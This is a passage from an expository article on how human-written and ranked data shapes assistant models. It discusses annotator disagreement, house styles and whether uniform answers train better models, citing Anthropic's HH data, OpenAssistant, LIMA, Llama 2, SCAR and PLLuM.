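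A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), describes each item in this preference data as a prompt, two responses written by a model, and a crowdworker's choice between them. The data can show how much people's judgements vary, but it contains almost nothing about how those people would have answered the prompts themselves. The one exception is that, late in the project, some crowdworkers could edit a response instead of just choosing one, which affected less than 10 per cent of the last batch of comparisons.

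The researchers collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately, so crowdworkers, unlike InstructGPT's labelers, never had to weigh one against the other. The researchers effectively made that tradeoff later, when they chose how much of each dataset to train on.

### Why Anthropic did not filter by agreement

Bai and colleagues thought human feedback was most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to turn into rules. They expected varied data to be very valuable, and hoped that a large, lightly checked dataset would be about as useful for the effort as a smaller, thoroughly checked one. They also guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would be good at judging responses.

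So they read some of the conversations written by the roughly 20 crowdworkers who had produced about 80 per cent of the data, and kept working with those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. This was still selection, but it favoured variety in what people asked for.

The researchers tried measuring agreement by having crowdworkers review one another's conversations, but the scores were a poor guide to quality. Difficult topics made the choice between the two responses less clear, so people who often raised them tended to get lower scores. Filtering by those scores would have removed some of the people whose conversations were the most demanding.

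On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63 per cent of the time, which the paper calls poor. Under the same assumptions as for InstructGPT's labelers, each person would pick the less popular response about one time in four, compared with one in six for those labelers.

The sample may have been unusually hard, since Anthropic's *preference models* (its name for reward models) also did several points worse on it than on other data. The figure compares crowdworkers with researchers, so it doesn't show how often the crowdworkers agreed with each other. Whether low agreement is a fault depends on the crowdworkers' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that agreement is a sensible check on people who stand in for the designers or report facts, but not on people meant to represent a population's preferences.

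The finished dataset records less disagreement than this policy might suggest. Crowdworkers could indicate how strongly they preferred a response, but the researchers dropped every comparison with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, so "somewhat better" counts the same as "far better". Each pair also has only one person's judgement, so, as with a single reference, nobody can tell where a group would have disagreed. Disagreement appears in the data only as inconsistency between similar items.

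### What the instructions and the chat channel still settled

The phrase "as they see fit" describes the lack of testing more accurately than it describes the amount of guidance. The researchers wrote to about 30 regular crowdworkers every day on Slack, a workplace chat service, to announce tasks, give advice and discuss difficult cases. This channel served much the same purpose as OpenAI's chat room.

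The written instructions also covered tone. The assistant should always be "polite" and "friendly", should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, and shouldn't fill the conversation with irrelevant chatter. In one worked example, a user wants to introduce a new dog to the family cat.

- The instructions call it a "great response" to recommend a slow, controlled introduction and a professional's help if serious problems arise.
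- They reject a cheerful request to hear more about the pets, because the assistant doesn't need a description to start helping.
- They reject advice from the assistant's "son Cody", who supposedly knows all about animals, as misleading, because an AI has no son.

The third ruling is about honesty, and most people would probably accept it without being told. The second is closer to a house style, since some users would enjoy the question. In a longer message on Slack, the researchers suggested asking the model why it is important to add machine screws when cooking pasta. They wanted the model to contradict the premise, much as OpenAI's evaluation instructions required.

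It is unclear how much this guidance affected labelers' choices. They were told to be very careful not to reward false claims, yet they often preferred responses with broken web links.

### OpenAssistant's reply trees

OpenAssistant collected answers that people wrote themselves, which Anthropic's data lacks. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. About 8,600 of the messages were synthetic.

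OpenAssistant stored its conversations as trees. One volunteer wrote an opening prompt, others replied to it as the assistant, and further volunteers continued from those replies as the user. Any path down from the opening prompt is a complete conversation. Other volunteers checked the messages for spam and rule-breaking, rated them on scales such as quality, creativity and politeness, and ranked competing replies.

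Of the 66,497 trees, 52,159 contain only a prompt with no reply yet. Another 10,968 are complete, averaging about 8.4 messages each. The settings published with the paper allowed at most two replies per message and set a target of nine messages per tree. A full tree could therefore have an opening prompt, two replies, one follow-up to each reply, and two replies to each follow-up. The settings changed during the project, so other trees may be wider. Two replies are a small sample of what 13,500 people might write, but they can be compared directly.

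### Uniform replies, varied prompts

*Guidelines*, published by LAION, the organisation behind the project's website, sets out a more explicit house style than the InstructGPT excerpt does. Contributors writing as the assistant should "talk in a friendly and approachable manner" and "keep replies concise". They should break long replies into paragraphs and use Markdown formatting for lists, tables and programs. When a user asks for the assistant's opinion, they should present at least two common viewpoints without attributing any of them to the assistant. In replies about medicine, law or chemistry, they should warn that a language model can be wrong. They should also be "consistent in the style and tone of the assistant".

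The rules for writing prompts instead ask contributors to vary their phrasing, their politeness and how much context they give. The project wanted the prompts to sound as if many different people had written them, while keeping the assistant's voice consistent.

OpenAssistant had thousands of volunteers and few moderators, so it relied on the volunteers to enforce its guidelines on one another. They had to rank replies by "how well they adhere to the guidelines", regardless of personal beliefs, and penalize missing warnings and poor formatting. They also earned points on public leaderboards when others ranked their replies highly, and could lose points when others voted them down. Both the writing and the ranking were prescriptive annotation in Röttger and colleagues' terms, even though the project kept more than one result.

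The guidelines told volunteers to be concise, but a progress bar below the reply box encouraged longer messages. Kilcher and colleagues still report that models trained on the data follow the guidelines to a high degree, though they give no figure.

### From two replies back to one

Several people ranked each set of replies in OpenAssistant, but the project lost some of the variety in their rankings when it merged them into one using a voting method called ranked pairs. For each pair of replies, the method counts how many people preferred each one. It then accepts these results from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would form a cycle with those already accepted.

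Suppose two people rank three replies A, B, C and a third person ranks them B, A, C. All three put C last, and two of them prefer A to B, so the merged ranking is A, B, C, the same as if everyone had agreed. A reward model trained on it learns that A is better than B, but not that one person disagreed.

The project also discarded replies when it trained its own models. It fine-tuned one version of Falcon, an openly available language model, only on the top-ranked conversations, so each prompt again had a single reference reply, chosen by vote.

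Keeping only the reply that wins such a vote makes the less popular style rarer without eliminating it. Suppose that half of all replies open with a list, and that three people choose between two independent replies to each prompt. If each person prefers the list with a probability of 80 per cent when only one reply has one, the list wins the majority about 90 per cent of the time. Half the prompts have one reply of each kind, so lists rise from 50 to about 70 per cent of the top-ranked replies. If each person prefers the list only 60 per cent of the time, lists rise to 57 per cent.

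A second version of Falcon was trained with a setting that appears to keep the two best replies, and its training data also included Dolly and several other datasets. The version that kept only the top-ranked reply scored higher when a language model judged its answers (1192 against 1053 on a chess-style Elo scale), but the second version scored higher on OpenAI's set of test tasks (0.44 against 0.26). The two versions differ in too many ways for these scores to show what effect the second reply had, or to test the claim that uniform data trains a better model.

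### How far replies to one prompt differ

Researchers could use the released trees to measure how much two volunteers' replies to the same prompt differ, but Kilcher and colleagues don't report this. They do mention anecdotal reports that users found OpenAssistant models less robotic and more human-sounding than commercial ones.

The closest available measurement comes from a much simpler task. *Growing a Tail* (2024) compared how people and language models answered open questions asking them to name figures, television series or cities. On the question about figures, ten people on the social network X cast 28 votes for 25 different figures. The models repeatedly gave the same few popular names.

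So when a question has many good answers, ten people can give answers that barely overlap. But this question was chosen to have many answers, and people who reply to a post on X aren't a random sample. The overlap also measures what people choose to mention, which a house style mostly doesn't dictate. Two volunteers explaining how to boil an egg would presumably overlap much more in content, but might still differ in length, warmth and layout.

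### What people disagree about

Two labelers may pick different responses because one missed a mistake, or because they want different things from an assistant. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual judgements from two preference datasets, with prompts mostly from real users. In MultiPref, four labelers compared each pair of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five labelers scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers derived preferences from the differences between scores.

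Labelers disagreed about which response was better in 39 per cent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2's. These figures leave out pairs where every labeler saw a tie or only a slight difference. HelpSteer2's original release left out examples with high disagreement, so the researchers had to use the full set of judgements to study them.

These rates depend on how many people judge each pair. If each labeler independently picks the more popular response nine times out of ten, three labelers will split on 27 per cent of pairs and four on 34 per cent. A rate of 39 per cent is therefore possible even when labelers usually agree.

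Zhang and colleagues read 100 disagreements from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. The last column below classifies those categories by whether the disagreement is legitimate variation or error.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% | Legitimate |
| Style: length | 38% | 44% | Legitimate |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% | Legitimate |
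| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Legitimate |
| Style: complexity | 10% | 10% | Legitimate, depends on the reader |
| Refusal: safety | 16% | 0% | Mostly legitimate, a matter of policy |
| Refusal: capabilities | 4% | 4% | Mixed |
| Refusal: comply or refuse | 5% | 4% | Mostly legitimate, a matter of policy |
| Refusal: two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% | Mostly legitimate, a matter of policy |
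| Mistakes and broken outputs | 14% | 24% | Error |

The shares add up to about 160 per cent in each dataset, because one disagreement can have several causes. The researchers agreed only moderately on which causes applied (κ of 0.59 and 0.58), so small differences between rows mean little.

Length is the largest category in both datasets. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift, and labelers choose between a 53-word answer and a 356-word one. A house style could settle the question of length for every answer, but some of the labelers it overruled would have had a good reason for their choice.

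Underspecified tasks are different because a guideline can tell labelers to ask the user for clarification. When one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a kind of database), one response described itself in the first person and the other displayed a command prompt. The user might have wanted either. OpenAssistant's guidelines tell contributors to ask in such cases, but a model that does so may receive a lower score. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model score responses to unclear prompts, those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94 out of 10, while those that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48.

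The refusal categories are much larger in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness data, where people were trying to provoke the model. The mix of disagreements depends on the prompts as well as the labelers. Even if these disagreements are legitimate, a company shouldn't necessarily allow both answers. A refusal and a careful answer may both be reasonable when a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, but a developer may want the same policy every time.

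Not every disagreement outside the last row is legitimate. In one capabilities example, the task is to work out "Three x 9 minus s3v3n", and according to one response, nobody can evaluate it. The expression fairly clearly means 27 minus 7, so that response looks like a plain mistake. A disagreement in the last row also doesn't always mean that a labeler was careless, because two people can notice the same flaw and differ on how much it matters.

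### Uneven quality and a narrow pool of people

OpenAssistant's openness made its quality uneven. In a survey of 270 volunteers, 59 per cent agreed that the messages they had rated or ranked were of really high quality, and 11 per cent disagreed. Some contributors pasted in answers from ChatGPT. The project banned those it caught, deleted their contributions and searched for phrases such as "as a large language model", but Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some such text probably remains. Pasted answers reduce variety as well as quality, because they all come from ChatGPT no matter how many volunteers submit them.

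Anyone could contribute to OpenAssistant, but 89 per cent of the volunteers who answered its survey identified as male, and the respondents' median age was 26. The project had advertised the survey on its chat server, so the most active volunteers were the most likely to answer. They may also have influenced the data most, because a small number of heavy contributors wrote a large share of it. Most of the messages are in English or Spanish.

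Anthropic's pool was narrow in a different way from OpenAssistant's, but in both projects the people free to disagree were a fairly small and similar group. About half of Anthropic's regular crowdworkers came from Mechanical Turk in the United States, and in a typical week that half supplied over 80 per cent of the regular group's comparisons. Of the 28 regular crowdworkers who answered a survey, 19 were white and none was over 54. Anthropic had tried recruiting internationally but found considerably lower quality in spot checks, and did not study the difference systematically.

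### A noisier training signal

OpenAssistant's reinforcement learning helped less reliably than InstructGPT's. For one model, it raised a language-model judge's score from 979 to 1068 but lowered the score on a programming test from 0.20 to 0.15. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this happened because their volunteers had ranked replies written by people, whereas OpenAI's labelers had ranked outputs of the model being trained. Disagreement among the volunteers may also have contributed.

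Anthropic's results on label noise are more encouraging. Bai and colleagues' preference models for helpfulness were well calibrated, so when a model gave a response a 70 per cent chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70 per cent of the time. A model trained on inconsistent choices can therefore still estimate accurately how often people will prefer a response.

But a calibrated model may still fail to predict where people disagree. Suppose people split 90 to 10 on half the pairs and 50 to 50 on the other half. A model that gives the favoured response a 70 per cent chance on every pair is perfectly calibrated, even though it doesn't distinguish nearly unanimous choices from even splits.

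Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models fail in much this way. They tested whether the difference between a model's scores for two responses could identify the pairs on which labelers strongly disagreed. On their measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the ordinary models got between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every labeler's judgement instead of the majority's kept the disagreement in the data but made hardly any difference to the results.

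They then trained a model to predict two numbers for each response, an average score and how widely people's scores would spread around it. This raised the result to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. The model still predicted individual preferences as well as the best ordinary models did. The improvement is modest, however, and the training method uses the share of labelers who called each pair a tie, so it needs several people's judgements of the same two responses, which Anthropic's dataset doesn't provide.

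## LIMA, Llama 2 and SCAR: whether uniform answers train a better model

Besides wanting a recognisable voice, developers have a technical reason to prefer uniform answers. A model should need fewer examples to learn one way of answering than to learn forty, partly because uniform answers lower the minimum loss that training can reach, and a model gets close to that minimum with less data.

But a lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers. Suppose labelers open half their answers with a list, and only 20 of the training requests are for recipes. By chance, 13 of those 20 answers might open with a list, so the model would open 65 per cent of its recipe answers with a list instead of 50 per cent. That raises the loss slightly, but if both kinds of answer are good, users are no worse off. The argument therefore needs evidence that models trained on uniform answers give better ones.

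### LIMA's 1,000 examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 prompt-answer pairs, with no reinforcement learning. They deliberately varied the prompts but kept the answers in a single style, that of a helpful AI assistant.

| Source | Examples | How the researchers fitted the answers to the style |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | 400 | Kept highly rated answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters; dropped any in the first person or that referred to other answers |
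| wikiHow, a site of how-to articles | 200 | Changed the opening "This article" to "The following answer"; cut links, images and some sections |
| A Reddit forum for short fiction | 150 | Picked answers by hand from the most popular posts |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | Edited some answers slightly to match their own |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | Wrote every answer in a uniform tone |

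Zhou and colleagues began many of their own answers by acknowledging the question. They report that this consistent format generally improved the model in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. They suspect that the opening helps the model reason, much as the prompt "let's think step by step" does. If so, the benefit comes from that particular format rather than from consistency itself.

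In the main evaluation, crowdworkers compared answers to 300 test prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's 43 per cent of the time, Claude's 46 per cent and Bard's 58 per cent. The answers from those three products date from April 2023. LIMA also beat the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-generated examples. When the researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers, they rated half of them excellent and six as failures.

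### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explain these results with the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. They propose that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

Later work supports part of this. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* reports that models performed well with examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning mostly changed the probabilities of stylistic tokens. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the superficial part of what a model learns in alignment and added only that part to an untuned model. That part accounted for much of the improvement,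 especially in safety and avoiding toxic text, but not all of it.

The hypothesis has also been hard to define precisely. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that its supporters cite different facts: that a few examples suffice, that few of the model's parameters need to change, or that a good prompt is enough. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning.

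If the hypothesis is right, models learn style more than knowledge from demonstrations, which makes guidelines more important. It doesn't favour a house style, though, because a "subdistribution of formats" could be narrow or wide. Two of LIMA's smaller experiments suggest that one dataset can teach several formats. Adding six examples with unusual structural requirements, such as a product page with set headings, greatly improved LIMA's answers to other structured requests. Adding 30 example dialogues raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45 to 76 per cent. If a few examples can teach one format, several thousand could teach many, provided the prompts indicate when to use each one.

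LIMA did not always answer in its intended voice either. The researchers had filtered first-person answers out of the Stack Exchange data, but when a user proposed drugging a neighbour's barking dog, the model replied that it had used Benadryl on dogs before.

### What LIMA's ablations varied

An *ablation* is an experiment that changes one factor to see how much it matters. For their ablations, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on different datasets. They sampled five answers to each test prompt and had ChatGPT grade each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 6.

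- *Prompt diversity.* A model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples scored significantly higher than one trained on 2,000 wikiHow examples, whose prompts are all "how to" questions.
- *Answer quality.* A model trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point higher than one trained on unfiltered answers.
- *Quantity.* Up to 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange examples brought no improvement.

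None of these ablations varied style alone, so LIMA does not test the effect of its stylistic choice. The quality ablation comes closest, but it removed the quality and style filters together. The half-point difference could come from better-rated answers, longer ones or a more uniform voice. The grading instructions also favoured certain formatting. An answer needed headings, bullet points or numbered lists to get a 6, while an equally insightful answer with a poor structure got a 5.

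The wikiHow result is, if anything, weak evidence against the uniformity argument. The Stack Exchange answers trained the better model, even though they came from many writers in over 170 communities, while wikiHow articles follow much the same layout. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, which is plausible, though they acknowledge that the two sources may differ in other ways.

*Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) also tested a much cruder rule than LIMA's careful curation, selecting the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from standard datasets. Models trained on these consistently outperformed models trained on LIMA's data, with GPT-4 and PaLM-2 as judges. Length is itself a feature of style, and language-model judges may overrate long answers, but the rule doesn't match the answers' tone or layout.

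### Llama 2 and the poorly written tail

Meta also used a fairly small set of demonstrations to train its assistant, Llama 2-Chat. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta set aside millions of examples from outside datasets, because many lacked diversity and quality, and hired vendors to supply new ones. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations when it had 27,540.

Llama 2's labelers had to write answers that were informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless. Where these conflicted, harmlessness came first, whereas InstructGPT's labelers had put helpfulness first in their training data. Candidates took four tests. Two measured agreement with Meta's own judgements, with pass marks of 80 per cent and 27 out of 31 questions, both stricter than OpenAI's soft cutoff of about 75 per cent. Reviewers then approved each answer, sent it back or made small changes, including to its "structure, cohesiveness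 and style".

*Llama 2* reports that data from different vendors could produce "markedly different" models, but it gives no figures and doesn't say whether the vendors' writers differed in skill, in style or in the prompts they invented. It also says that even proficient labelers write very differently from one another, and that a fine-tuned model learns this diversity, including "the tail-end of poorly executed annotation".

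The complaint in this remark is about bad answers, though people could read it as an argument for a house style. An answer can follow a house style and still be bad, as with the tomato advice. Reviewers can remove bad answers and still keep several good styles.

Meta collected more comparisons rather than writing a stricter style guide. In a manual check of 180 examples, the researchers found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the labelers' own, so they moved effort from writing to ranking. They argue that people probably differ less when choosing between two answers than when writing one, and that a reward model quickly learns to give the worst answers low scores. This fits the evidence of a tail of poor answers, but a good answer in an unpopular style can also lose a comparison, as with OpenAssistant's merged rankings.

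### SCAR's two kinds of consistency

Li, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, tested uniform answers much more directly. They divide style into two parts.

*Linguistic form* covers how an answer is put: its function words (such as "the" and "because"), tone, sentence structure, punctuation and layout. *Instructional surprisal* measures how unexpected its content is, given the prompt. When asked about sorting algorithms, GPT-3.5 reliably suggests merge sort or quicksort, while people sometimes name something as odd as StoogeSort. The researchers measure surprisal mainly by perplexity:

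PPL(y | x) = exp(−(1/N) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

Here N is the number of tokens in the answer and the logarithm is natural. The sum, with its minus sign, is the training loss from earlier, so perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 4 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

A dataset counts as consistent if these measures have a low standard deviation across its answers. This differs from agreement among labelers, because each answer responds to a different prompt. A guideline such as "use a list for steps and prose otherwise" would make answers more predictable, but the dataset would score as less consistent on the layout measure than one written entirely in prose.

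### Human answers against model answers

Li and colleagues paired the same prompts with three kinds of answer. People wrote the original answers. For "referenced" answers, a chat model rewrote the human answer but kept its meaning, which mainly changes linguistic form. For "direct" answers, the chat model responded without seeing the human answer, which also changes the content. The chat models were GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2-Chat. For this comparison, the researchers dropped prompts where rewriting had changed the surprisal too much, which left 407 of LIMA's 1,000 prompts.

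They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each version and compared each resulting model with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended questions. A larger Llama 3 model judged which answer was better, with a correction for length. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness and correctness of 100 training answers from each version.

| Training answers | Spread in variety of function words | Average perplexity | Spread in perplexity | Helpfulness / correctness | Win rate against GPT-4 |
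|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 20.49 | 4.42 | 1.53 | 3.86 / 4.14 | 1.93% |
| GPT-3.5, referenced | 18.43 | 4.02 | 1.52 | 3.79 / 4.00 | 3.64% |
| GPT-3.5, direct | 16.06 | 2.51 | 0.64 | 3.91 / 4.16 | 5.67% |
| Llama 2 70B, referenced | 16.51 | 3.51 | 1.45 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 3.96% |
| Llama 2 70B, direct | 15.63 | 2.09 | 0.42 | 3.85 / 4.22 | 6.25% |
| Llama 2 13B, referenced | 13.64 | 3.10 | 1.19 | 3.75 / 3.89 | 3.77% |
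| Llama 2 13B, direct | 14.22 | 2.06 | 0.38 | 3.29 / 3.48 | 6.22% |

At first sight, this is good evidence for consistency. Every model-written version is more uniform than the human one and trains a better model, although most have quality ratings similar to the human version's. The direct answers from the smaller Llama 2 model are rated clearly lower than the human answers, but training on them still gives more than three times the win rate.

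The human answers in the table come from LIMA, which experts curated for a uniform style, but they are less consistent than the machine-written versions on most of the paper's measures. The standard deviation of average sentence length, for instance, is 49 words for the human answers and 17 for GPT-3.5's direct ones. This isn't very surprising, since four-fifths of LIMA's examples came from outside sources, but it means that LIMA succeeded with a set that was only loosely uniform.

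### Whether consistency explains the gain

Consistent answers may also be better answers. Li and colleagues try to account for this by comparing versions with similar ratings, but the ratings come from one language model and a small sample, so they could easily miss differences in quality that matter for training. Large differences in quality clearly matter. When the smaller Llama 2 model answered programming questions directly, its answers were consistent but often wrong, and training on them produced a worse model than training on its rewritten answers.

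Consistent answers were also more predictable. The seven versions in the table above rank in the same order by average perplexity and by its spread, and in almost the same order by win rate. The researchers calculated perplexity with Llama 3 8B, the model they then trained. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of answers that resemble one another from the benefit of answers to which the model already assigned a high probability.

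Other work makes it more credible that answers train a model better when they fit its own style. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that similarly detailed answers to the same questions can train a model differently, and that matching the model's linguistic style is crucial. It also warns that perplexity is an unreliable measure of that match, because step-by-step or redundant wording can lower perplexity without improving training. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) describes a method that gathers several existing answers to each prompt and selects among them. If fit matters, a house style helps only when it suits the model, and the best style may differ between models.

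A bias towards chatbot prose in the judging may also explain part of the gain. A model trained on a chatbot's answers learns to write like a chatbot, and the judge was another chatbot. Li and colleagues report that their judge agrees with people 67.5 per cent of the time, slightly more than people agree with each other, but this doesn't rule out the bias, because people may share it.

Programming tests avoid that problem because software can run the code. The researchers trained Code Llama 7B on answers to 10,000 programming questions from Stack Exchange. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt passes the tests, and Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts does.

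| Training answers | Spread in variety of function words | Spread in perplexity | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 22.27 | 1.41 | 31.65% | 46.63% |
| GPT-3.5, referenced | 7.95 | 0.31 | 31.66% | 48.82% |
| GPT-3.5, direct | 7.75 | 0.28 | 35.11% | 49.68% |

Rewriting made the answers far more consistent in both respects and raised Pass@10 by about 2 points, but Pass@1 didn't change. The direct answers were hardly more consistent than the rewritten ones, yet training on them raised Pass@1 by about 3.5 points. Something other than consistency must account for most of that gain, perhaps content that was easier for the model to learn. In a smaller set of 944 questions, filtered to keep the surprisal of human and rewritten answers similar, rewriting raised Pass@1 from 26.6 to 29.8 per cent. So uniform form may help when data is scarce, which is roughly what one would expect from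 the learning-efficiency argument.

### How SCAR selects examples

Li and colleagues used their findings to build a selection method, Style Consistency-Aware Response Ranking, or SCAR. It gives each prompt and answer a score R, and trains the scoring model to put direct answers above referenced ones and referenced answers above human ones. For a pair in which yᵃ should rank above yᵇ, the ranking loss is

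max(0, α − R(x, yᵃ) + R(x, yᵇ))

This is zero once yᵃ scores higher by at least the margin α. Pairs count only if GPT-3.5 rated both answers above a quality threshold. The researchers then score a new dataset and keep the top few per cent.

SCAR selects answers that resemble a chat model's. Such answers also resemble one another, so the selection is more consistent even though SCAR never compares the selected answers with one another. When it picked the top tenth of 10,000 examples from Dolly, the dataset written by Databricks employees, the spread in function words and perplexity fell. But lists, headings and bold text became more than twice as frequent and their spread nearly doubled, so the selected answers were less consistent in layout than the full set.

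The results depend a lot on the dataset.

| Data | Full set | SCAR's selection | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, a mixture of datasets, used for OLMo 7B | 320,000 examples: 3.86 | 2,500 examples: 4.08; 5,000 examples: 5.64 | Win rate |
| Code-change data, used for StarCoder 15.5B | 13,000 examples: 37.85 | 2,500 examples: 40.14 | Average of Pass@1 and Pass@10 |
| GPT-3.5 answers from several sources | 10,000 examples: 3.64 | 1,000 examples: 6.61 | Win rate |
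| Dolly | 10,000 examples: 2.34 | 1,000 examples: 2.67 | Win rate |

The Tulu result is the most striking, because training on under 1 per cent of the data gave slightly better results than training on all of it. However, the researchers compared their own models with official ones that other teams had trained on the full Tulu and code-change sets, so differences in training could account for some of the gap. The Dolly result is the most relevant to human demonstrations, but the improvement is a third of a percentage point, which is small enough to be noise.

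Choosing the longest answers also gave 6.61 on the GPT-3.5 data. Li and colleagues argue that this supports their explanation, because length is a strong indicator of style. But on Dolly the longest answers gave only 1.27, the worst result of any method at that size. Their framework can count length as style when selecting by length works, which makes the explanation hard to test.

More recent selection research doesn't necessarily use style. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) select examples by how much each one helps a model with related prompts when included in the context. Their method outperformed existing ones when data was limited, and harder examples tended to help less. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes researchers as still divided between large datasets and small curated ones.

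A better test of uniformity would compare training on one style with training on a mix of styles, while holding the quality and predictability of the answers fixed. It should also try more than one uniform style, such as terse prose and chatbot-style lists, because a benefit that appeared only with the lists would come from the lists rather than from consistency.

### Whether benchmark scores register lost variety

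These evaluations mostly measure the quality of single answers. In LIMA's human study, crowdworkers saw one answer per model for each prompt. Its ablations used five answers per prompt but averaged their grades, so five identical answers would score the same as five different ones of equal quality. AlpacaEval win rates don't measure variation either. A model that came to answer in only one style could keep the same score, or score higher if the judge preferred that style.

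Pass@10 is a partial exception. Suppose one model always solves the same 30 per cent of problems and always fails the rest, while another has an independent 30 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Both have a Pass@1 of 30 per cent, but the first has a Pass@10 of 30 per cent and the second about 97 per cent. SCAR's results on this measure are fairly favourable to uniform data, because models trained on the more consistent GPT-3.5 answers also did better over ten attempts. But variety raises Pass@10 only when it leads to working code, so the measure does not capture different explanations of the same program.

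*The Price of Format* (2025) sampled 32 answers to each of 805 AlpacaEval questions and counted only the one a reward model rated best, so the scores didn't measure how much the answers varied. Simple prompts without the usual chat template produced more varied answers but lower scores. A plain natural-language instruction scored higher than the full template, which suggests that good answers don't require rigid chat formatting.

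A narrow style can also make a model brittle in ways that ordinary benchmarks miss. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) placed small constraints on the form of models' answers. Under these constraints, instruction-tuned models kept only 49.8 per cent of the factual claims in their normal answers, and judges preferred the normal answers in 77 to 100 per cent of comparisons. Models without instruction tuning showed no systematic collapse, and the paper concludes that instruction tuning ties a model's competence to narrow templates. The experiment did not compare training on uniform demonstrations with training on varied ones, so a house style is only one possible cause.

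## PLLuM: a detailed style guide for a Polish assistant

The developers of PLLuM, the Polish Large Language Model, are among the few to publish a house style in enough detail for outsiders to see which answers it rules out. Six Polish research institutions built PLLuM, a family of models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, with money from Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs. A public assistant based on it opened in February 2025, according to *Polish language model PLLuM is available* (2025), an announcement from NASK, one of the six institutions. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) describes the instruction data and summarizes the guidelines followed by the people who wrote the data.

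People wrote or adapted 38,106 of the training examples, just under half. Another 33,789 came from existing labeled datasets, which the team used templates to convert into prompts and answers. Many of these answers are a single word, such as "True" or "False", so the house style has little effect on them. Language models wrote the remaining 5,679, some in response to prompts that specified style and format in detail.

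### Writers, training and review

More than 50 labelers worked on the data under employment contracts. All had university degrees, mostly in linguistics or another humanities subject, and computer science graduates handled the technical tasks. New labelers trained for four weeks, and the team met weekly to discuss current and new tasks. Senior labelers, all with doctorates, reviewed every example and sent back comments on anything that needed fixing. The team kept adjusting the guidelines during the project, as OpenAI did.

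This is much closer supervision than OpenAssistant's volunteers or Dolly's contributors had. The labelers produced 47,295 examples, including those held back for testing. That is around 900 each, about three times as many per person as InstructGPT's labelers. The hiring probably standardized the writing too, because linguistics graduates are likely to share a fairly strict idea of good Polish before they read any guidelines.

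### Why the project did not measure agreement

Pęzik and colleagues did not calculate inter-annotator agreement for the written answers. They argue that agreement scores suit labeling and rating tasks, which have definite answers, but not most of their tasks, such as writing e-mails and long dialogues. They are right about whole texts, since two good e-mails may share few words.

But many of the project's rules amount to yes-or-no questions about a finished answer, such as whether it is formal or whether a review gives a verdict. Two reviewers could have checked the same few hundred answers independently, and κ would have measured how consistently they interpreted the rules. When a single reviewer checks an example, the rules are applied as that reviewer understands them, and weekly meetings can only correct the differences that somebody notices. So the project has no measure of how consistently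 its writers followed the guidelines, even though consistency was one of the main aims of its controls.

*PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project did test agreement among the people who judged answers for its preference data. These labelers first rated and ranked 100 examples that experts had already labeled, and only those who agreed with the experts often enough could continue. If labelers later gave different judgements on similar prompts, reviewers looked for a misunderstanding or a gap in the guidelines, as in the prescriptive annotation that Röttger and colleagues describe.

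### Register and grammatical gender

Questions in the data may be informal, but "model responses should always be formal". The exception is a task that calls for an informal text, such as an e-mail to a close friend. The choice between formal and informal is hard to avoid in Polish, because a writer has to address the reader with either the polite "Pan" or "Pani" or the familiar "ty", and the verb changes to match. A model trained on text by writers with different habits might switch between the two in one conversation. A formal voice also suits public administration, one of the uses the developers intended.

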